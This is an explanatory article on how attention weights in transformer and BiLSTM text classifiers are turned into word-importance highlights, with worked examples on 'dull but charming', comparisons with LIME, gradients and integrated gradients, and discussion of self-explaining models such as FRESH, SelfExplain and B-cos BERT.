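# Attention highlights in text classification: how self-attention and similarity scores become word importance, and when the result misleads

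## How does a transformer classify a text, and what is an attention highlight?

Text classification assigns a label to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of several topics for a news story. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and then repeatedly mix these vectors in a step called attention. For each position in the text, the network computes weights that determine how much that position draws on each of the others.

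An attention highlight is a text coloured by attention weights, with dark words for large weights and pale words for small ones. Researchers and software tools often make these highlights because the weights are easy to extract and can supply one number per word. To judge whether the dark words really are the reasons behind the label, a reader needs some knowledge of what the weights do inside the network. The simplest way to get that knowledge is to follow one short text through it.

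### From words to vectors

A classifier might label the film review "dull but charming" as positive. The classifier in this example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google in *BERT* (2018). BERT cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It splits a rare word into several tokens, but the three words here can count as one token each. BERT also adds a marker, the [CLS] token, before the text and a separator token after it, which makes five tokens in all.

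Each token then receives an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two published versions. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two texts it belongs to, which matters only for paired inputs such as a question and a passage. The vector for "charming" does not reflect the earlier words "dull" and "but" until attention adds that information.

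### One step of attention

BERT takes its attention step almost unchanged from the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the new vector for the position being updated. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write the step for a single query as

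$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t .$$

Here q is the query of the position being updated, k_t is the key of token t, and v_t is the value vector of token t. The dot product q · k_t multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The query and key vectors each have d entries (64 in the smaller BERT), and u runs over all the tokens. The similarity score is q · k_t / √d. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives attention weights α_t that are positive and sum to 1.

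For example, if the dot products of the [CLS] query with the five keys are 0 for [CLS] itself, 8 for "dull", 0 for "but", 16 for "charming" and 8 for the separator, dividing them by √64 = 8 gives scores of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72, 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 14.83, gives weights of 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18.

Without the division by √d, "charming" would take more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because the dot product of two random vectors tends to grow with the number of components. They suspected that very large scores make softmax's gradients almost vanish, which hampers training.

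The last part of the step is the weighted sum. Suppose that one component of the value vectors is −3 for "dull", 2 for "charming" and 0 for the other tokens. The same component of the output is then 0.18 × (−3) + 0.50 × 2 = 0.46. The network repeats this for every component, and it repeats the whole procedure with the query of every other token. Stacking the five resulting sets of weights gives an attention matrix:

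| Position being updated | [CLS] | dull | but | charming | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| charming | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| separator | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Each row sums to 1, but the columns need not. The matrix is not symmetric, because queries and keys come from different learned matrices. For example, [CLS] puts a weight of 0.18 on "dull", while "dull" puts 0.10 on [CLS]. For classification, Lopardo and colleagues keep only the [CLS] row, because in their model the label depends only on the output for the [CLS] query. In the example, half of the mixture arriving at [CLS] is the value vector of "charming", but the row contains no reference to the label "positive".

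*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists attention matrices and highlighted sentences as separate types of explanation for text. An attention matrix shows how the words relate to one another, whereas a highlighted sentence shows how much each word contributed to the prediction. An attention highlight presents the matrix as a highlighted sentence.

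### Many heads, many layers, one label

Each layer of the smaller BERT performs the attention step twelve times in parallel. Each of the twelve units, called heads, has its own query, key and value matrices and so produces its own attention matrix. The layer joins the twelve outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues preferred several heads to one because a single head can only average, which blurs different kinds of information together.

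A residual connection then adds the layer's input back to the attention output, and a normalisation step rescales the sum. Next, a small feed-forward network, made of two linear maps with a non-linear step between them, processes each position separately. It also has a residual connection and a normalisation step. Because of the residual connections, a token's input vector still contributes to the next layer's input, whatever the attention weights are.

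The model has twelve such layers in sequence, so a single pass over "dull but charming" yields 12 layers × 12 heads = 144 attention matrices. The larger BERT, with 24 layers of 16 heads, yields 384. A highlight with one colour per word has to reduce these matrices to a single score for each word.

What an attention weight refers to also depends on the layer. In the first layer, the weight on "charming" applies to a vector computed from that word and its position. From the second layer on, the vector at that position also contains information from the other words, such as "dull" and "but".

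After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the final vector of the [CLS] token, which Devlin and colleagues call C. A linear layer computes the label scores CWᵀ, where W is a learned matrix with one row of 768 numbers for each label. With two labels, W has 1,536 numbers, the only parameters added to those BERT learned in its general training on unlabelled text. Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, and the classifier chooses the label with the higher probability.

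This arrangement is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, describes it and adds that the [CLS] vector discards useful information from the other tokens and the intermediate layers.

In the last layer, only the [CLS] row of each head can affect the label, because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. In the eleven earlier layers, every row can affect it. Information from "dull" can pass into the vector for "but" in layer three and then into [CLS] in layer seven, without any [CLS] row having a large weight on "dull".

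### Where the habit of reading weights as importance began

Attention heatmaps are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a system that translates English into French with a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. For each French word, the system computes a set of weights over the English words. The paper plots these weights as a grid of grey squares and uses the grid to show which English positions the system treated as more important. In one sample, the weights correctly match "zone économique européenne" to "European Economic Area" in reverse order.

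In translation, this reading could be checked, because anyone who knows both languages can tell which English word a French word translates. A classifier gives a whole text one label, such as "positive", which doesn't translate any particular word, so the same check isn't available.

Researchers still applied the practice to classifiers. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) placed attention on top of a recurrent network and called the result a "normalized importance weight". They coloured words blue and sentences red in Yelp restaurant reviews, and words such as "delicious" and "terrible" stood out. They also found that the weight on "good" tended to be low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, which they took as a sign that the model captured importance in context.

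In their tests, a version of the model that gave every word and sentence equal weight scored only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower across the six data sets, which suggests some caution about how much the weights contributed to accuracy. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, used a model that computed several sets of weights for each text. To display them, they added the sets together and rescaled the result into one score per word. This was an early example of the compression needed to show a transformer's weights as one score per word.

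By 2019, it was common to claim that attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) listed half a dozen papers that made this claim and admitted that one of the two of them had made it too. The original transformer paper contains a milder claim, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

### A classifier with a single attention layer

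Much of the evidence about attention highlights comes from a simpler design than BERT. Its first part is usually a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that read the text in opposite directions. Joining their states at word t gives a vector h_t. In the notation of Jain and Wallace, the rest of the classifier is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \text{softmax}(\phi(h, Q)), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \hat{\alpha}_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

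The function φ scores how well each state h_t matches a query vector Q. φ can be the scaled dot product or a small network, vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q), with learned parameters v, W₁ and W₂. A classifier that reads a single text has no question or second sentence to supply Q, so the designer either makes Q a learned vector or leaves it out. The output layer, with parameters θ and activation function σ, turns the weighted sum h_α into the prediction ŷ.

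Here each word position has exactly one weight, so there are no heads or layers to combine. The weighted sum is the only route from the text to the label, with no residual connection that bypasses the attention step. If a position's weight is zero, its state cannot reach the output directly.

Even so, each weight applies to a state, not a word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that these states may already contain information from other inputs. In a BiLSTM, the state at "charming" can include information from "dull". The case for reading weights as importance is therefore strongest in this design, but still imperfect. In a transformer with 144 matrices and a bypass around each of them, the weights determine the result less directly.

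The model that Lopardo and colleagues analyse lies between the two designs. It has several heads and a [CLS] query like BERT, but only one layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward network. These simplifications allow exact formulas but make the model somewhat less realistic.

### Faithful and plausible highlights

A highlight implies that some words mattered more to the prediction than others. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of such an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

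*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example that has the first quality but lacks the second. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism labelled 94 per cent of unseen posts correctly. For one post, the paper's explanation method highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject and which no human would have picked. But "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those texts were in the atheism class, so the classifier was able to learn the word as a shortcut. The highlight looked absurd because the classifier was relying on irrelevant words.

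An unfaithful highlight is harder to notice when it looks plausible. Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which the attention highlight falls on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". This looks plausible, but whether it is faithful is disputed, and studying the highlighted text more closely will not settle the question.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. To illustrate the danger of a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model, they describe a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model is perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful it is for a given model and set of texts.

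### Other ways to score a word

To test attention highlights, researchers often compare them with other measures of a word's effect on the output. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) calls the general approach feature attribution. Five methods recur in this literature. Below, f is the classifier's score for the predicted class and x_t is the embedding of token t.

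The **gradient** of f with respect to x_t measures how steeply the class score changes when the embedding changes slightly. It is a vector, which researchers usually reduce to one number by taking its length. A large value means that the output is sensitive to small changes at that position, not necessarily that the word there produced the output.

**Gradient times input** takes the dot product of that gradient with x_t, giving a single number that can be positive or negative. Bastings and Filippova say this measures saliency, the effect of the actual word on the prediction, while the plain gradient measures sensitivity.

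**Leave-one-out** deletes a word, or replaces its embedding with zeros, and records how far f falls. It applies the erasure approach of *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) to one word at a time, so a text of n words needs n + 1 runs of the model. The altered text may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change in f can come from the input being unusual.

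**LIME**, the method behind the "Posting" example, repeatedly deletes random sets of words from the text and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original text, and reports the coefficients of a few words as the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original text.

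**Integrated gradients** addresses a failure of plain gradients that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly raised the output. Their method starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as an all-zero embedding, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input. For component i of the input, the score is

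$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, da ,$$

where a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly the amount by which the output rose. The scores always add up in this way to the difference between f(x) and f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Attention weights also have a fixed sum, but it is 1 for every text, whatever the classifier's output.

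## Is an attention highlight an inherent or a post-hoc explanation?

LIME and integrated gradients take a finished model and calculate afterwards which words mattered. A model computes attention weights, by contrast, while making its prediction. Whether this makes an attention highlight a direct record of how the model reached the label depends on what counts as an inherent explanation and on how much is added to the weights to produce the highlight.

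### Two kinds of explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides ways to make a model interpretable into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if people can understand how it works. In the strictest sense, a person could step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. In a weaker sense, each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a prediction but may not reveal how the model made it. His examples include saliency maps, written justifications and lists of similar cases. He calls the division "not absolute", since some post-hoc techniques are also attempts to work out what a model's parameters do.

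In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for decisions such as bail and parole. These models have a form simple or constrained enough for people to follow, and they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. A post-hoc explanation of a black box can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make the original unnecessary.

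That argument applies best to a second model built to imitate the first, so it does not apply to attention weights, which are not a second model. Rudin's other criticism, that an attention map marks a region of the image but does not show what the network does with it, does apply. In one of Rudin's examples, the map offered as evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map offered as evidence that the same photograph shows a transverse flute.

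Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs verifying. Their example is attention, which earlier papers had counted as inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness. They would put inherent and post-hoc explanations through the same tests.

### Where the literature puts attention

Researchers have not agreed on whether attention is an inherent or a post-hoc explanation. *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) lists attention heatmaps under inherently interpretable models. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) puts attention signals under self-explanatory methods, which produce explanations as part of training. Lopardo and colleagues contrast attention with post-hoc methods such as LIME.

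Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, start from the opposite premise, that transformers cannot provide interpretations "out of the box" and researchers therefore typically turn to post-hoc techniques. They then build their own word scores from attention matrices. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, also combine attention across a transformer's layers, and call the results "post-hoc, token-level importance scores". Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, treats attention as one of several ways to explain a complex model after training.

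The split partly follows the type of model. Yan and colleagues use attention on top of a BiLSTM, and Lopardo and colleagues analyse a single attention layer, so in both cases the weights are nearly ready to display. Mylonas and colleagues and Neely and colleagues work with BERT-like models, where somebody has to decide how to combine the attention matrices. But the type of model can't fully explain the split, because even a single set of weights needs interpreting before anyone can treat it as a measure of word importance.

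### What the model computes and what the highlight adds

Suppose a highlight colours "charming" dark in the review "dull but charming". The colour reflects a large weight that the model gave to the vector at that position. A reader who takes the highlight as an explanation also infers that the vector stands for the word "charming" rather than a mixture of words, and that a large weight means a large effect on the class score. In a transformer, the highlight must also summarise many weights in one colour.

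The model performs none of these extra steps. So a weight can be part of the prediction, while the claim "this word mattered this much" is an interpretation that someone adds later. The interpretation may still be right, and for one kind of model it is possible to prove when it is.

Take the classifier with a single attention layer again, where α_t is the weight on the vector h_t, and write w for the output layer's vector for the class. The class score, before any softmax or sigmoid, is

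$$f = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(w \cdot h_t).$$

The second step is exact because it only moves w inside the sum. The readout of position t, w · h_t, is the score the class would get if all the attention were on that position. The class score is therefore the sum over all positions of the attention weight times the readout.

This sum gives each word's exact contribution if two conditions are met. Each h_t must depend only on word t and its position, so that the term α_t(w · h_t) measures that word's contribution alone. The highlight must also show this whole term, not just α_t.

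The second condition is easy to underrate. In the running example, the [CLS] query gave weights of 0.18 to "dull", 0.50 to "charming" and 0.18 to the separator. Suppose the readouts for the positive class are −3 for "dull", 2 for "charming" and 0 for every other token. Multiplying each weight by its readout gives −0.54 for "dull", 1.00 for "charming" and 0 for the rest, which add up to 0.46. A highlight of the weights would colour "dull" and the separator alike, although the separator adds nothing and "dull" takes away more than half of what "charming" adds.

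Could the weights ever be enough by themselves? They would be proportional to the terms only if every attended position had the same readout, say c. But the weights sum to 1, so the score would then be c however the model distributed its attention. The weights alone give exact contributions only for a text on which they make no difference to the score. (A highlight that claims to show the size of each contribution but not its direction has slightly more room, since readouts of c and −c would also do.)

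Even the full term describes only the computation that took place. If the reviewer had left out "dull", softmax would have redistributed that word's weight among the remaining tokens. With the other query and key vectors unchanged, the weight on "charming" would rise from 0.50 to 0.61, and the score would rise by 0.76, from 0.46 to 1.22, although "dull" subtracted only 0.54. A word's exact contribution and the effect of deleting it are different quantities, and a highlight can't show both with one colour.

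### Which models meet the conditions

The one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues study does, because each of its value vectors depends only on one token and its position. With K heads, their definitions give token t the contribution

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_t^{(i)}\, W_\ell^{(i)} v_t^{(i)},$$

where i numbers the heads, v_t is the token's value vector and W_ℓ is the part of the output layer that belongs to the head. The same product of weight and readout is the leading term in their formulas for LIME and for gradients.

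Token contributions remain exact with several heads if we multiply each head's attention weight by that head's readout before averaging across heads. Suppose two heads give a token weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with readouts of 1 and −4. The token's contribution is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4))/2 = 0, even though its average attention weight is 0.5.

A BiLSTM classifier doesn't meet the first condition, because each of its states combines information from neighbouring words. The sum over positions is still exact, but each term now depends on more than one word. Jain and Wallace's experiments fit this analysis, since attention agreed better with other importance measures when the encoder computed each word's vector without using its context.

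A full transformer also fails it from the second layer on. Neely and colleagues point out that studies of individual heads tacitly assume each vector stays tied to its own token, which may not be true once information mixes across layers.

Lopardo and colleagues expect their analysis to extend easily to residual connections because these are linear, but a highlight made only of attention weights leaves those connections out.

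The non-linear steps are harder to deal with. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If one word supplies 2 and another −3, the total is −1 and the output is 0. Without the second word the output would be 2, and without the first it would still be 0. The unit's rule doesn't determine how to divide the 0 between the two words. BERT's feed-forward networks contain non-linear steps of this kind, and its normalisation rescales each vector by an amount that depends on all of its entries. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could grow as they pass through a deeper network.

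An attention highlight for a transformer is a post-hoc explanation, even though the attention weights are part of the model's computation. A highlight would be an inherent explanation if the model had a single attention layer over word vectors that carry no context from other words, and the highlight showed each word's attention weight times its readout. Most attention highlights in practice come from more complex models and show less of the computation, so they need the same testing as LIME or gradients.

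### Linear models and select-then-predict models

If a highlight of an ordinary transformer is post-hoc, one response is to build a classifier whose explanation is exact from the start. The oldest candidate is the linear bag-of-words model. It ignores word order, counts how often each word j occurs, and computes

$$f = b + \sum_j w_j n_j ,$$

where n_j is the count, w_j a learned coefficient and b a constant. The product w_j n_j is exactly what the word adds to the score. The attention formula above resembles this one, with the readout as the word's coefficient and attention rescaling it for each text.

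Exact contributions don't make the whole model easy to understand. Lipton denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, since nobody can take in thousands of coefficients at once. The coefficients also depend on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age or weak immunity. A bag-of-words model also can't treat "not good" as more than "not" plus "good" unless its designer adds word pairs as features.

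Select-then-predict models allow a more powerful classifier but restrict which words it receives. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together, one to select words from the text and one to predict the label from those words alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) separated the two stages in a system called FRESH, which takes importance scores from an ordinary trained classifier, keeps the top-scoring words, and trains a new classifier on them. If the scores are attention weights, attention determines which words the new classifier receives, rather than only highlighting words after the prediction.

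This design guarantees that an unselected word can't enter the second network. But the first network still processes the whole text, and the guarantee doesn't cover its choice of words. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *B-cos LM* that both parts are neural networks, so how the first selects words and how the second uses them remain opaque.

Joint training makes this worse, because the selector can encode the label in its choice of words. For example, it could detect from the full text whether a review is positive or negative, then select a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The second network learns this code and predicts accurately. The highlighted comma shows exactly what the second network received, but it doesn't show why the review counts as positive. The same problem can occur when the highlight looks sensible. In "dull but charming", the selector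 could pick either adjective, and the second network would base its prediction on that word. The real decision between the two words would have happened in the selector.

FRESH partly addresses this problem. Its training doesn't reward the scoring model for helping the second classifier, so it doesn't encourage the two to develop a code. But the scores still come from a model that processed the full text, so the choice between "dull" and "charming" can still depend on the label that model predicts. Another remedy is to train a third network on the unselected words and penalise the selector when that network predicts the label well. This discourages the comma code, which would leave all the words that indicate the label unselected, but it can't show how the selector weighs one such word against another.

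### SelfExplain

SelfExplain, by Rajagopal and colleagues, keeps the full text and adds explanation layers to a transformer. It works with phrases instead of single words. A parser splits the text into phrases, and the system represents each phrase by the average of its tokens' final vectors.

A local layer then scores each phrase. After a simple non-linear step, it uses the difference between the phrase's vector and the [CLS] vector to represent the text without that phrase. A linear layer and softmax turn this difference into class probabilities. The phrase's relevance is the probability of the predicted class for the full text minus its probability for this reduced version. A second, global layer finds the phrases in the training data whose vectors are most similar to the [CLS] vector. Both layers also predict the label, and training minimises their errors along with the main classifier's.

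SelfExplain predicts the label from the [CLS] vector through the usual output layer, so removing both explanation layers from the trained system would leave every prediction unchanged. Its explanations are therefore not inherent by the definition used here, despite the name. Joint training still ties them to the model more closely than explanations added after training.

Rajagopal and colleagues report that the local layer's labels agree with the main classifier's with an F1 score of 96.6 per cent, and the global layer's with a score of 100 per cent. Matching labels are only weak evidence that the layers and the classifier have the same reasons for choosing them. In a more direct test, removing the top-ranked phrase from 50 sentences lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 14 per cent, so the local layer does find phrases that matter. But the phrase vectors come from the transformer's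 last layer and already contain information from the rest of the sentence, a problem that attention weights share.

The global layer shows that an explanation can reveal the label without giving the reason for it. Rajagopal and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict sentiment from the explanations alone. With phrases from the global layer, it reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the full text. They suggest that the retrieved phrases help to disambiguate the text. The accuracy may also be higher because the system retrieves the phrases with the same vector that determines the label, so it can turn an ambiguous sentence into plainly positive or negative phrases from elsewhere. For a joke about a film that felt as long as a dog-sled race, the global layer returned "exploitation piece" and "heart attack". These phrases show that the model classified the sentence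 as negative, but neither occurs in it.

### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues change the computation itself, so that an exact sum over words survives all the layers. Their starting point is that a network can act as a linear map whose matrix depends on the input. An attention step already has this form, because once the weights are fixed it only adds up vectors. An activation function such as BERT's GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input. What spoils the sum is mainly the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. B-cos models drop them, along with the activation function in BERT's output stage. For a given text x, the class scores then equal

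$$f(x) = W(x)\,x ,$$

where W(x) is the product of the matrices of all the layers. The contribution of a token is the dot product of its embedding with the corresponding part of W(x). These contributions add up to the class score and can be negative. Attention weights are among the ingredients of W(x), together with the value matrices, the feed-forward networks and the residual connections that an attention highlight leaves out.

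An exact sum can still be noisy, with small contributions scattered over irrelevant words. The second change addresses this. In place of an ordinary linear unit w · x + b, the model uses

$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With B = 1 the extra factor disappears. With B = 1.5, an input of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 gives about 0.85, while one with a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.16. Weakly matching inputs thus lose most of their influence, and training favours weights that match the relevant patterns closely. Wang and colleagues apply both changes to a pre-trained model such as BERT and then fine-tune it on the classification task.

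Faithfulness was measured by masking the words that each explanation ranked highest and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several amounts of masking. On IMDB film reviews, the probability fell by 74 points for B-cos BERT. For an ordinary BERT, it fell by 58 points with the best post-hoc method and 27 with attention.

Part of this gap comes from the model rather than the explanation. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts for hate speech detection, gradient times input scored 19 points on an ordinary BERT but 45 on the B-cos version, so masking the right words changes the B-cos model's output more. The B-cos model's own explanation scored 60, still clearly better than gradient times input on the same model. However, with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, two post-hoc methods on a model trained for faithfulness did better on HateXplain than the B-cos explanation.

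An exact sum also doesn't settle what a single word's score means. Wang and colleagues found that the phrase "not good" tends to receive a sensible total, but that "good" sometimes scores positive and sometimes negative within it, even when the overall sentiment is the same. The matrix W(x) depends on every word in the text, so the contribution of "good" can change with the words around it while the sum stays exact. A high value of B also made the model overpredict toxicity in posts containing the word "black". In the HateXplain test set, 49 per cent of these posts were labelled toxic, but a B-cos model with B = 2.5 predicted toxic for 74 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary BERT.

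### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that making a model interpretable must reduce its accuracy, but the claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, which does not include raw text. The results for text are mixed. The two select-then-predict models in the table could use at most 20 per cent of each text. RGFS-SA is of the same general type, but its training also used words that people had marked as reasons.

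| Self-explaining model | Data set | Ordinary model, accuracy (%) | Self-explaining model, accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' selector, top words | SST | 90 | 74 | Rajagopal and colleagues |
| FRESH with [CLS] attention | SST | 90 | 81 | Rajagopal and colleagues |
| SelfExplain with RoBERTa | SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | Rajagopal and colleagues |
| RGFS-SA | HateXplain | 80.8 | 80.1 | Wang and colleagues |
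| B-cos BERT | HateXplain | 80.8 | 78.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| B-cos BERT | IMDB | 94.1 | 91.0 | Wang and colleagues |

SelfExplain is the only one of these models that loses no accuracy, and the only one that keeps the ordinary route from text to label. The others restrict that route and lose accuracy, by amounts that vary considerably. When Wang and colleagues gave the B-cos model extra general training on unlabelled text before fine-tuning, its accuracy on IMDB rose to 92.9 per cent, about one point below the ordinary BERT.

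## How do many attention matrices become one score per word?

A highlight of the sentence "the plot is unwatchable" colours four words. If BERT splits "unwatchable" into three pieces and adds its two markers, the sentence has eight tokens. Each of the smaller BERT's 144 attention matrices then has 64 weights, for a total of 9,216. Reducing these weights to one colour per word takes seven steps.

| Step | Usual options |
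|---|---|
| 1. Combine the heads in each layer | mean, maximum, product, or one chosen head |
| 2. Combine the layers | last layer, mean, product, or one chosen layer |
| 3. Reduce the matrix to one score per token | [CLS] row, [CLS] column, column means, or column maxima |
| 4. Deal with special tokens | drop [CLS] and the separator, or keep them |
| 5. Pool the pieces of split words | sum, mean, or maximum |
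| 6. Normalise | make the scores sum to 1, divide by the largest, or stretch them from 0 to 1 |
| 7. Colour | choose a colour scale |

Mylonas and colleagues count the combinations for the first three steps. They take the mean or the product of the H heads, or use any single head. They allow the same choices for the M layers, and four ways to get one score per token. That makes (2 + H)(2 + M) × 4 variants, or 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 for a model with 12 heads and 12 layers. The count leaves out the maximum over heads, which Lopardo and colleagues treat as an explanation in its own right. Including it gives 840 variants, and three ways to pool subwords bring the total to 2,520.

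Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that researchers should report a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it. Their survey covers methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, not attention, but the advice applies just as well to attention highlights because some of the choices above change which word scores highest.

### Combining heads and layers

Averaging the heads and summing them are both common. With 12 heads, the sum is 12 times the mean, so both rank the tokens in the same order. Mylonas and colleagues leave summing out of their catalogue for this reason. The two are not equivalent for attention rollout, described below, which adds another term to the matrix before combining the layers.

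The mean and the maximum can disagree when a single head focuses sharply on one word. Suppose one of twelve heads gives a word a weight of 0.90 and each of the others gives it 0.01. The mean is 0.08, so a word that gets 0.10 from every head ranks higher. With the maximum, the first word ranks higher, with 0.90 against 0.10. An entry-by-entry product is the strictest option, since one near-zero weight is enough to push a word to the bottom of the ranking.

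The choice doesn't always matter. In one example review from Lopardo and colleagues, the mean and the maximum both rank "popular" first, whereas none of the LIME and gradient explanations do.

Mylonas and colleagues suggest selecting a single head, because different heads learn different relations between tokens. Their procedure uses the same head number in every layer, so selecting head 3 and then taking the mean over layers averages head 3 of layer 1 with head 3 of layer 2, and so on. But head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in one layer, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, changes this average without changing any prediction. The problem affects 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 of the 784 variants. Selecting a head makes more sense if the layer is fixed as well.

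Choosing a layer involves a trade-off. First-layer weights apply to single tokens but are eleven layers away from the label. By the last layer, the weights feed directly into the final [CLS] vector, but they apply to mixtures of words. Averaging over layers counts both kinds equally.

Attention matrices can be multiplied across layers in two ways. Multiplying entry by entry gives a high score only to pairs of tokens with large weights in every layer. Matrix multiplication, which attention rollout builds on, combines weights along chains of tokens, such as from [CLS] to "but" in one layer and from "but" to "dull" in the layer below.

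### From a matrix to one score per token

The attention matrix for "dull but charming" in the first section shows how much the third step can matter. The table applies the four operations from Mylonas and colleagues' catalogue to this matrix and adds the diagonal, which holds each token's attention weight on itself.

| Operation | dull | but | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] row | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
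| [CLS] column | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Column mean | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Column maximum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

"Charming" is far ahead in the [CLS] row, ties with "dull" in the [CLS] column and falls behind it on the diagonal.

The [CLS] row is easiest to justify in the last layer, where no other row can affect the label. In an eight-token text, a column mean for that layer averages the one relevant row with seven irrelevant ones, though column means are easier to defend in earlier layers. The [CLS] column measures how much each word draws from [CLS], which in the last layer has no effect on the prediction.

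In *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (2021), Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues present AttViz, an online tool they built for exploring trained transformers. AttViz uses the diagonal of each attention matrix. They call only these diagonal weights "self-attention", although most researchers use the word for the whole mechanism, and they say only that the diagonal "possibly corresponds" to a token's relevance. They are right to be cautious, because a large diagonal weight means that a position mostly kept its own information in that head, which is not the same as passing it to [CLS].

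For each token, AttViz can show the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation or entropy of the weights across heads. The standard deviation helps identify words whose weights differ widely between heads. For example, weights of 0.30 and 0.04 from two heads have a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

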